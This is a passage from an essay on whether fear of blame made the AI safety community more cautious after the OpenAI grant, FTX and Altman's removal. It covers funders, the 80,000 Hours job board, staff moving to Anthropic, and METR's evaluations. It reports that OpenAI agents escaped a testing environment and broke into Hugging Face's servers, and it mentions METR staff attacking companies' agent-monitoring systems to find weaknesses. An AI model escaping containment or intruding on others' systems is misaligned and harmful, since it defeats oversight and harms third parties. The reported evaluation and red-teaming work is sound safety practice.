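Some funders already publish part of the data this would require. UK AISI, the government institute where Irving worked, reported that the first round of its alignment fund drew more than 800 applications, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may have the best data, because it asks each evaluator how much they would value extra money for each project, including projects that end up with nothing. Those records should show whether donors, who make the final decision, passed over controversial projects that evaluators rated highly, and whether this became more common after 2022.

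Such a study would still miss any project that an organization dropped before applying, after the kind of hint Habryka described.

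## Whether safety organizations have kept away from AI companies

Safety organizations can fund a frontier AI company, sit on its board, send people to work there, evaluate its models or take its money. Since 2022 they have done less of some of these things and much more of others. People who say fear of blame has made the safety community timid most often cite its distance from these companies. The example makes sense, because the OpenAI grant and the attempt to remove Altman both involved getting close to such a company, and a nervous organization might decide never to do so again.

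### Grants and board seats

No safety funder seems to have made a grant like the $30 million one to OpenAI in 2017 since then. Before 2023, wealthy allies of the safety community also invested in Anthropic, which researchers founded in 2021 after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives, saying they wanted to put safety first. By 2026 money was moving the other way, and the OpenAI Foundation was expected to become one of the field's largest funders. Even without fear of blame, funders had reason to stop offering these companies grants, because $30 million would hardly matter to OpenAI now.

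Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley have all left OpenAI's board, and safety funders do not appear to have sought another seat. They could turn one down to avoid blame only if a company offered it, and a company that can raise billions of dollars elsewhere has little reason to offer a charity a seat. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can, in theory, significantly control the company, so a grant is no longer the obvious way to influence how a company is run.

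### The job board dispute

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, runs a job board that includes vacancies at AI companies. In July 2024 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board.

Raemon thought OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless. It had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it by threatening shares they had already earned. Two waves of safety researchers had left, and several in the second wave said they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. According to TNW, a technology news site, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged 20% of its computing power to it, then dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left.

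Raemon did not think everyone should refuse to work at OpenAI. A few people with strong principles and a clear plan might do some good there, but a job board also reaches people who know little about the company and would be easy to mislead. Raemon admitted that OpenAI probably wouldn't care about losing the listing, but wanted the job board to stop giving it free help and misleading job-seekers about it.

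The head of the job board replied that they too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. The job board had already limited its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work, but would keep those because a listing was not an endorsement. They argued that even a reckless OpenAI would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world would be better off if it succeeded.

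The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety jobs were really about safety. One critic estimated a 60% chance that a listed alignment job was ordinary work on making models more capable, with some lip service to safety. The head of the job board judged jobs mainly by team. They were keen for people to join Alignment Science and Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks, but were less sure about some jobs in Safety Systems. They would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety.

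TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that leaders for each type of risk still reported to its head of safety. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that listing the team's jobs in 2024 was a mistake, because nobody knew then what would happen to the team. Critics could fairly cite the end of the Superalignment team, because that came before the dispute over the listings.

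Another commenter argued that anyone able to do useful safety research at OpenAI already knew it was hiring, so a listing would mostly sway people who were hesitating. The argument was weaker for security jobs, since a security specialist might not have thought of applying. A commenter who disliked hard rules against bad employers agreed that listing the safety research jobs had little value, but thought it also did little harm.

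Some people wanted 80,000 Hours to separate the employers it was willing to endorse from those where a good person might still do useful work. One commenter objected to letting concern about appearances shape the list. They thought it clearer to recommend the most useful jobs than to do so "except when we don't like being associated with something". That exception would have been a clear example of a defensive choice, and the job board did not adopt it. It kept the jobs and rewrote its notices to warn applicants about OpenAI. Raemon called the result an improvement.

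Fear of blame is a poor explanation for what the job board did, since it could have ended much of the criticism by dropping OpenAI. Fear explains the earlier cuts to its listings a little better. One critic had emailed the staff 14 months earlier and complained in public five months earlier, and said they had removed just one listing after the public complaint. The staff tightened the list properly only that spring, six months after OpenAI's board crisis, when prompted by news of departures and secret agreements at the company. They may have been responding to new evidence or to embarrassment.

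The cuts also did not extend to Anthropic. The same critic counted 33 Anthropic jobs on the board at the time, and later critics complained that 80,000 Hours was still encouraging talented engineers to work at the company.

### People moving into the companies

Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant, now works at Anthropic. He is married to one of its founders, so his move is weak evidence of what an ordinary safety researcher would do. But he would not have joined if his main aim had been to avoid being blamed for another AI company.

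In an interview, Karnofsky stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic and described when he would stop development if he ran an AI company. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, but not just because it had become very capable. If the signs were unclear, he would consider what stopping would achieve. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. A safety advocate inside a company could therefore believe that a model might be dangerous and still favour continuing, which is part of the worry for people who want to keep their distance.

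Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited him to the work and wanted to see at first hand the pressures he had been writing about. He also thought a frontier company could do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most capable models and sharing evidence of danger. He took several objections seriously:

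| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by speeding up the race. | He expects it to do more good than harm, but is less sure than he would like. His own work could be worthwhile even if he is wrong about the company. |
| Safety advocates should try to slow AI down, which is easier from outside. | Slowing down is extremely important, but people also need to learn how to make AI safe. Companies can help to slow development, too. |
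| Too much of the field's talent is already there. | This is a real problem, and he is adding to it. |
| Staff can't speak freely. | He needs approval only for writing about his work at Anthropic, and would see losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. |
| The company will change what he believes. | He has already published his main views and plans to stay in touch with people who see things differently. |
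| His move will make Anthropic look safer than it is. | He has said publicly that Anthropic has a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment. |

He also raised the objection that the job itself, writing better instructions for AI systems, would not help much if the main danger comes from systems that ignore their instructions. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying.

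Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest about money. One asked why he would accept shares in Anthropic, since he would lose a lot if he concluded that the company should stop. He agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He planned to take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family, and might give them up later. An Anthropic employee said the value of their own shares had almost no effect on their judgement compared with their friends, status and wish to avoid hurting people's feelings. Someone replied that people do not notice everything that influences them.

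Carlsmith thinks advanced AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. Anyone who joins Anthropic while holding those views invites blame.

We can infer little from his decision about what Open Philanthropy would do, because an organization can keep its distance from a company while its staff leave to work there. But if many people have made the same move, the field as a whole has not retreated from the companies. A LessWrong commenter estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the people in effective altruism who work on safety, weighted by talent. The commenter had kept spreadsheets for years and checked the figure with other people. A simple list of organizations gave a higher share, which the commenter thought was an overcount.

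Weighting people by talent can change the estimate a lot. If 30 of 100 people worked at Anthropic and each counted as three because of their talent, Anthropic's share would be 56% rather than 30%. Another commenter doubted the estimate, especially if it included people in non-technical jobs. A columnist counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, about 200 of them at OpenAI. That count presumably included many people with no connection to effective altruism, so it does not contradict the estimate.

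Some of the distance comes from the companies. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Anthropic of playing down its ties to the movement, noting that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to donate to charity and once lived in a group house with Karnofsky. If the critic is right, one possible reason is that FTX and the board crisis had made ties to the movement embarrassing.

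### The case for keeping a distance

People who avoid the companies often have reasons that do not depend on how any of the three episodes ended. One critic accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, lobbying to kill or weaken regulation, and breaking the company's founding promise. Others object that it moved from cautious research to selling models to Amazon and the military. In his post, Carlsmith listed further complaints from the safety community: that Anthropic had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, made secret agreements that stopped people from criticizing it, and revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models improve.

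Some people disagree with these complaints. One LessWrong commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier. In the job board dispute, another argued that OpenAI had never promised to avoid military work, and that calling a policy change a broken promise makes it harder to hold companies to the promises they did make. That warning seems fair for Anthropic's revised policy too. When a company weakens its published rules, outsiders have a reason to trust its next rules less, but whether it broke a promise depends on what it had said about changing them.

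Keeping a distance from AI companies can also protect independence. An Effective Altruism Forum post describes how the effective altruism movement could lose its independence unintentionally. The movement encouraged people to join AI companies, some of those companies became very valuable, and employees who grew wealthy are now donating to the movement. Organizations that ought to criticize the companies could come to rely on money from the companies' shareholders.

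Donations from Anthropic employees could be large. According to one employee, the company matches share donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. On those terms, if an early employee donated $10 million in shares, charities would receive $40 million. A small non-profit that hoped for some of this money might soften a report on Anthropic even if nobody asked it to.

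Another concern is the loss of safety researchers to AI companies. One commenter thought Anthropic's hiring had done massive damage to the supply of technical safety researchers elsewhere, but that hiring by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had not.

None of these reasons is defensive. A researcher who turns down a well-paid job at Anthropic because she thinks the company makes a catastrophe more likely is acting on her own view of what is best, even if she is wrong. Criticizing a company for its secret agreements or lobbying is not outcome bias either, because the company chose these actions, and they were not results it could not control.

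One commenter asked Raemon whether removing the jobs put principle ahead of consequences, since OpenAI would fill them anyway, probably with people who cared less about safety. Raemon replied that, judging by the record of departures, working inside OpenAI as a safety-conscious person had not helped much. They disagreed about what would work, and fear of blame isn't needed to explain either view.

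### Outside evaluation

Outside testing of AI companies' models has grown from almost nothing, which suggests that safety organizations have not retreated from the companies. METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, had its first full year of operation in 2023. It has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot ways of assessing risk.

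In March 2026 METR published the results of one staff member's three-week attempt to find weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. It also tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release that year and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Few safety organizations had close to this much access to AI companies before 2023.

METR's hardest assignment came after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total and focused on about a week of the agents' activity. Ajeya Cotra had previously written about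 AI takeover at Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, which had once funded OpenAI.

This closeness also raises doubts about independence. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But a LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had the power to redact it, refuse access in future and stop providing free use of its models. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had supplied data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

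METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise, for example by letting companies drop out silently. METR sent companies a draft a week before publication as notice, but did not ask for their approval. Offering a silent exit may get more companies to take part, but readers then cannot know whether a missing company never joined or left because it disliked what it saw.

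### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, a dispute inside OpenAI raised the question of whether company staff could safely work with METR. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

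OpenAI said in its first statement that its own investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three published a four-page letter a week later. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and denied telling a news outlet about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

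Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT staff had not done so. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

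OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct including several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has not said publicly what the violations were, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety, and it may have reasons to keep the details private.

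The lack of detail matters even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who talks to METR now knows that a colleague with the same job was dismissed, and that he attributes this to how he did the job. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong, if anything, is safest telling METR as little as possible. That would be a defensive choice if the employee thought METR ought to know more. The letter warned of this kind of chilling effect. It also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access.

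So far the work has not visibly stopped. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October. Some or all of the testing may have happened before the dismissals, so their publication shows only that OpenAI's relationship with METR lasted until then. A better sign would be whether METR gets as much access for its next investigation and whether OpenAI's staff are as forthcoming.

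METR also has to protect what companies tell it. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of sensitivity, from public to restricted even within METR. These rules can reassure a company that its secrets are safe, but they can't protect an employee whose company later objects to something they shared.

### Taking the companies' money

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It relies on foundations, individual donors and pooled funds, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. Even with these restrictions, it reported in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

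A smaller organization might find such a rule much harder to keep. If Coefficient Giving turns it down and an Anthropic employee offers $500,000, it might have to close if it refuses. Whether it should accept depends partly on what it does. The money is less of a risk to a group that trains new researchers than to one that publishes safety ratings of Anthropic, because ratings need readers' trust to be useful. Pooled funds make the decision harder, since an organization may not know how much of a grant came from shares in an AI company.

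METR discloses that it accepts large amounts of free model use from AI companies, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its donation rule therefore allows a valuable gift from OpenAI but bars a $100 donation from a junior OpenAI engineer who has no influence over METR's conclusions. If METR cared only about reducing the companies' influence, it would worry about the free use first. But outsiders can easily understand and check a ban on donations, and an evaluator's warnings do little good if people think an AI company paid for them.

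## What each of the three episodes teaches

Since 2017, critics have complained that safety funders get too close to the people they are supposed to keep in check. METR's refusal to take money from AI companies addresses that complaint. Such critics think the community deserved the blame for the three episodes and has learned too little since.

In May 2024, one forum author estimated that effective altruists had spent thousands of hours asking how they had missed the signs that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. The author thought the evidence against Altman was already at least as strong as the evidence against Bankman-Fried had been before FTX collapsed, yet the movement was still encouraging talented young people to work in the AI industry. Someone replied that this drew too strong a lesson from FTX. In their view, people can work with a ruthless businessman without trusting him, and the world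 does not divide neatly into bad actors who destroy everything they touch and everyone else.

Neither of them could settle the matter by pointing to how FTX ended, because Bankman-Fried's guilt is not evidence about Altman. A mistake in how people made their decisions could carry over from one case to the other, though. One way to find such mistakes is to ask whether the criticism would still hold if the decision-makers had known and done the same things but the result had been good. For example, someone who drives home drunk deserves criticism even if she arrives safely, while a sober driver who skids on black ice mostly doesn't.

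A criticism can pass this test and still be wrong for other reasons. The test applies only to past decisions, so people can still change their expectations after a surprise. Hindsight bias makes it easy to cheat, so objections that people wrote down before the result, as several did with the OpenAI grant, deserve more weight.

### What the OpenAI grant was for

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the wider partnership that included the board seat (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know leading researchers and to make work on AI risk more respectable.

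Open Philanthropy thought that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It was right about OpenAI's importance, and it had allowed for the possibility that its partnership with OpenAI would achieve little.

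Some people thought the board seat was cheap, since $30 million was 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously the public support of a leading safety funder. If the money did matter, the funder was helping to expand an organization that Hoffman thought would make AI more dangerous. Hoffman expected that within a year or so, people deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI among the funder's safety grants and take that as an endorsement. A commenter doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it had famous founders and was already getting all the talent it wanted.

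The 3% figure probably understates how much the money mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million. The grant would have covered nearly a third of that.

Another objection from 2017 concerned the funder's advisers. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while they worked as researchers at OpenAI. They also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this itself. A forum commenter compared the OpenAI grant with one to MIRI, a non-profit that did theoretical research on AI risk. All four technical advisers on the MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured that approach, so they were likely to be sceptical of MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have found similarly sceptical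 advisers for the OpenAI grant.

Open Philanthropy talked to other organizations before making the grant, including some focused on safety. Someone who disliked OpenAI's technical approach replied to the commenter that the grant still seemed like a pretty good idea, but agreed that the published explanation did not reflect well on the funder.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, ten months before the board crisis. He agreed that speeding up AI was bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said the grant did more than boost OpenAI, because it gave Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions. He argued that funders in general should study the possible harms until further study is hardly worth the effort, then go ahead if the benefits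 still look larger. By that standard, critics have to show that the funder didn't study the harms enough, and their best evidence is its choice of advisers.

### Fowler's argument

In 2024 Stephen Fowler made a much harsher case on LessWrong. It had three premises:

1. OpenAI is not giving safety enough priority over making its models more capable.
2. This was the default outcome, because companies and people rarely turn down huge profits and power.
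3. Decision-makers who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have nothing at stake.

Fowler concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, should have any part in future decisions about AI safety.

Few people in the discussion disputed the first premise, but it does not show that the grant made OpenAI worse. In an earlier discussion, a commenter who had looked back at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought OpenAI would have got going without the money. The most likely difference was that OpenAI would have needed to raise funds sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm before 2019. In that case, the grant delayed the for-profit arm.

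Someone answered that AI research depends partly on luck and that money buys more attempts. Suppose each $1 million experiment has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With $100 million, OpenAI has a 63% chance of at least one, and a $30 million grant raises that to 73%. But if OpenAI could raise $1 billion without the grant, the grant would make almost no difference. So the harm depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere, and people who knew the company disagreed with outsiders about that.

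The second premise matters most because it concerns what the funder should have expected. One person objected that OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017. Others replied that non-profits can pursue wealth and power too. Fowler added that a funder should be exceptionally cautious with any group whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Another commenter suggested looking for people who had predicted at the time that OpenAI would go this way. Hoffman came close to predicting this. Someone else said they had argued publicly since 2018 that trying to influence AI companies from the inside would fail because of the incentives.

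These early warnings are some evidence of foresight, but most large grants attract a few objections. If one in ten observers objects to any given grant, every failed grant will have had critics who seem to have predicted its failure. To judge their foresight, we would also need to know how many grants they wrongly expected to fail.

One reply to the third premise was that many of the people who made these decisions believe AI could kill them and everyone they know, so they already have a good deal at stake. Others worried that punishing people for failed bets would discourage good bets.

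Even if all three premises are true, Fowler's conclusion needs the grant to have been an obvious mistake beforehand, as one critic pointed out. Fowler agreed that this was the claim, and accepted as fair the criticism that the premises needed more support. When people asked what was wrong with the grant itself, Fowler gave more specific charges, most of which depend on the ending:

| Fowler's charge | If OpenAI had become a model of caution |
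|---|---|
| The board seat achieved little, because the board could not get rid of Altman | The charge disappears |
| The grant helped OpenAI look safer than it was | The charge disappears, because OpenAI would have deserved its reputation |
| The relationship led people to work at OpenAI | Many people would count this as a benefit |
| The money went straight to an organization trying to build AGI | The charge stands if speeding up AI is harmful in itself |

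The charge about the board seat clearly fails the test. One person pointed out in reply that when the board removed Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would not return. If he had stayed out, Fowler would hardly have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy had known much more about OpenAI than the average bettor in those markets. That is a reasonable point about what the funder could have predicted, but it needs evidence from before 2023.

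Other people's opinions of the grant also changed with the news. When OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power in 2023, someone in a forum discussion wrote that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile. Another commenter noted that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that total grew 4.2-fold a year, as the computing power used in training had, the pledged amount would be less than 0.1% of it by 2027. On 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's removal, someone wrote that the bet still seemed good as of 5:36 p.m., but three days later Altman was set to return.

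A single bad result is also weak evidence about the person who took the risk. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky put the chance that any one person's work on AI does good in the very long run at barely over half. He has an obvious interest in that view, but many others share it. Suppose careful funders succeed 55% of the time and careless ones 45%. Someone who thought a funder equally likely to be careful or careless should, after one failure, put the chance of carelessness at 55%, which is far too low to justify banning anyone from the field.

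The objection to the advisers passes the test, because relying on people who worked for the applicant would have been a weakness in Open Philanthropy's process even if OpenAI had turned out very well. The personal ties later mattered in a way that nobody seems to have predicted. Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest when he left the board, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. One commenter thought that losing the safety community's board seats was a worse mistake than paying for one.

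People still disagree about whether a safety funder should have backed a company that was trying to build AGI. Hoffman was right that the endorsement had a downside, whatever happened next. Whether the benefits outweighed it depends on how likely OpenAI was to become careless and how much a director could do about it, and people disagreed about both in 2017. One commenter guessed that effective altruists working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but still thought the grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy had ever made.

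### FTX without the fraud

Most FTX grantees were in no position to see evidence that Bankman-Fried was stealing, so the weakest criticism of them is that they should have known. FTX's customers missed the theft too, and they had far more at stake. If FTX had been honest, nobody would have criticized charities for failing to audit a cryptocurrency exchange. Someone who had seen evidence of fraud and kept quiet would deserve blame however things ended.

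Other criticisms would apply even if FTX had committed no fraud. Its grantees would have lost their funding just as suddenly if the company had been honest but gone bankrupt when cryptocurrency prices fell. If a donor has a 10% chance of going bankrupt each year, a charity that relies on that donor for three years has a 27% chance of losing its main source of money. The charity can take the money and still keep a reserve or look for a second donor. Even without the fraud, the Future Fund's ties to Longview would also have needed explaining.

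No one clearly had the job of checking on the movement's most famous donor. In *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot*, Karnofsky (2022) asked for time to think before drawing lessons, and he added his conclusions in March 2023. He'd had some concerns about Bankman-Fried and FTX, but had largely thought they weren't his responsibility because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with either. In hindsight, he wished he had noticed how closely people were coming to associate Bankman-Fried with effective altruism. He thought this had made it important to find out whether the association was bad and whether to keep a distance, whoever had caused it.

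This lesson passes the test. When about half the staff of a donor's company leave at once, someone should ask them why before the movement holds the donor up as an example. The answer might have been an ordinary dispute over pay. But if five organizations each have a few worries and each assumes checking is someone else's job, nobody puts the worries together.

Before FTX collapsed, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer had suggested reforms to MacAskill, including protection for whistleblowers and spreading funding decisions among more people. By her account, he said he was busy and would pass them to his team, and she never heard back. After the collapse, he said he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. Cremer thought the measures had been a good idea before the collapse and still were, and she did not claim that FTX had proved her right. She described them as standard protections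 against misconduct in large organizations. She also thought that asking only whether they would have prevented this disaster missed the point, since they might have reduced the risk without removing it.

Cremer credited FTX with adopting one of the ideas. Its Future Fund let many outsiders make grants with its money. She thought this was great but doubted that anyone had studied how well it worked. Spreading out grant decisions did not protect grantees from the donor, however, because all the money still came from Bankman-Fried.

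Some people drew the wrong lesson from FTX while it was doing well. Before the collapse, Karnofsky was coming to think that Open Philanthropy should be less cautious and quicker to trust its intuitions, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding that way and partly because the Future Fund's outside grantmakers had caused few immediate problems. He suspected that peer pressure had also played a part. This was outcome bias in favour of risk, and it seems to have drawn much less criticism than the caution that came later.

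The day after Karnofsky's post, a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out similarities between FTX and OpenAI. Effective altruism had inspired or funded both, both took big risks with other people's money or lives, and both had lost many employees over safety or ethics. Non-disparagement agreements also helped keep the details from the public. Wei Dai wrote this a year before the board crisis, so the comparison did not depend on how the crisis ended. When someone raised non-disparagement agreements with Karnofsky in 2022, he said he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. A critic later complained that he could have asked his contacts there. This is the best evidence that the community learned too little from FTX, because someone who had concerns, or at least good reason to have them, again did not look into them.

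People still disagree about whether FTX made it less valuable to recruit people into effective altruism. Karnofsky thought it did, partly because one of the movement's biggest apparent successes had turned out to be harmful. This surprised a professional community builder, who blamed extreme utilitarianism, risk-taking and reliance on billionaires, and saw only a weak connection to recruitment. Another organizer argued that cutting funding would backfire, because groups that had to compete for money would pursue growth even harder and neglect the checks that might catch someone like Bankman-Fried.

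Karnofsky's argument partly depends on how FTX turned out, because if FTX had been honest, Bankman-Fried would have counted as a great success for recruitment. A more careful version of the argument is that estimates of recruitment's value were wrong even before FTX collapsed if they counted the good a billionaire recruit might do but left out the harm. The collapse is a single, very large example of that harm, so it is hard to say how much to lower the estimates.

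### Removing Altman and how the board did it

Whether the directors should have removed Altman is a separate question from whether they did it well. When the board lost, many people concluded that it had been wrong to remove him and had also handled the removal badly.

More evidence about the board's decision to remove Altman emerged in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner said the process had begun partly when Sutskever confided his own concerns to her, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, describes testimony from a former director who had voted to remove Altman because of a pattern of lies and deception. Mira Murati, the former technology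 chief who briefly replaced Altman, said he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman said there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk had accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

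The law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed Altman's removal for a committee of OpenAI's new board. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board had a clear interest in the result, since it had inherited the decision to bring Altman back. 9to5Mac (2024) noted that the new board's statement never explained why the old board had lost trust in him.

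WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not drive the board's decision. This weakens a popular account that safety advocates tried to stop OpenAI because its technology frightened them. Safety may still have mattered indirectly, since directors who learn about a major launch from social media can't oversee its risks.

The lesson that the board's defeat shows it was wrong to remove Altman therefore fails the test, though he might have deserved to stay. If OpenAI's staff had accepted his removal and gone back to work, the directors would have had the same evidence about his honesty.

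The criticism of how the board removed Altman is much stronger. WilmerHale found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors thought that removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilize OpenAI. Fortune (2023) reported that within days more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, as had Sutskever. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company.

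In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever himself called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. His 52-page memo to the independent directors included screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Murati. He had believed her account of several events without checking it with the other people involved. He said he had since learned that first-hand knowledge is important in such matters and that second-hand reports should prompt further investigation.

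The haste came after a long build-up. RTÉ reports that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence for the directors. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports only that he had spent about a year thinking about his concerns. Either way, he had time to ask the people named in the memo what had happened, though asking them might have alerted Altman.

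OpenAI's directors should have checked the evidence and had an explanation ready to publish before they removed Altman. This lesson would hold even if the removal had succeeded, because 700 employees would still have deserved to know why they had a new boss, though fewer might have complained. Altman told the court that the board had offered him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026), and he would have had the same complaint if he had lost his job permanently.

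It's less clear whether the directors should have won over staff and investors first. Sutskever said in his deposition that he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. If each person the directors told had a 10% chance of leaking the plan, the risk of a leak would have been 27% with three people and 65% with ten. A leak might have let Altman organize the same revolt before the board could act.

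The need for secrecy is a poor excuse for the directors' silence after they announced Altman's removal, though, because a fuller explanation could no longer warn him. They may have had legal reasons to say little, or wanted to protect the people who had talked to them, but they could have worked out with a lawyer beforehand what they would be able to say.

The directors also seem not to have agreed on what they would do if the company collapsed. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it could be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought it was definitely not consistent at that point. Toner's view is defensible for a non-profit whose mission is to benefit humanity. But directors who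 might have to choose between the mission and the company need to discuss that choice before they do something that forces them to make it.

### Less risk or better checks

Some of these lessons would have stopped people from taking a risk, while others would have let them take the same risk more carefully.

| Lesson | What following it would have involved | Does it mean taking less risk? |
|---|---|---|
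| Get advice from people who don't work for the applicant | Asking a few sceptics about OpenAI | No, the grant could still have gone ahead |
| Do not back companies that are trying to build AGI | No grant and no board seat | Yes |
| Make someone responsible for checking a major donor | Talking to people who had left Alameda | No, unless they found something |
| Put less value on recruitment | Fewer grants for community building | Yes |
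| Check the evidence and prepare an explanation | Interviewing the people named in the memo | No, the board could still have removed Altman |
| Win over staff and investors first | Telling more people in advance | It lowers the risk of a revolt and raises the risk of a leak |

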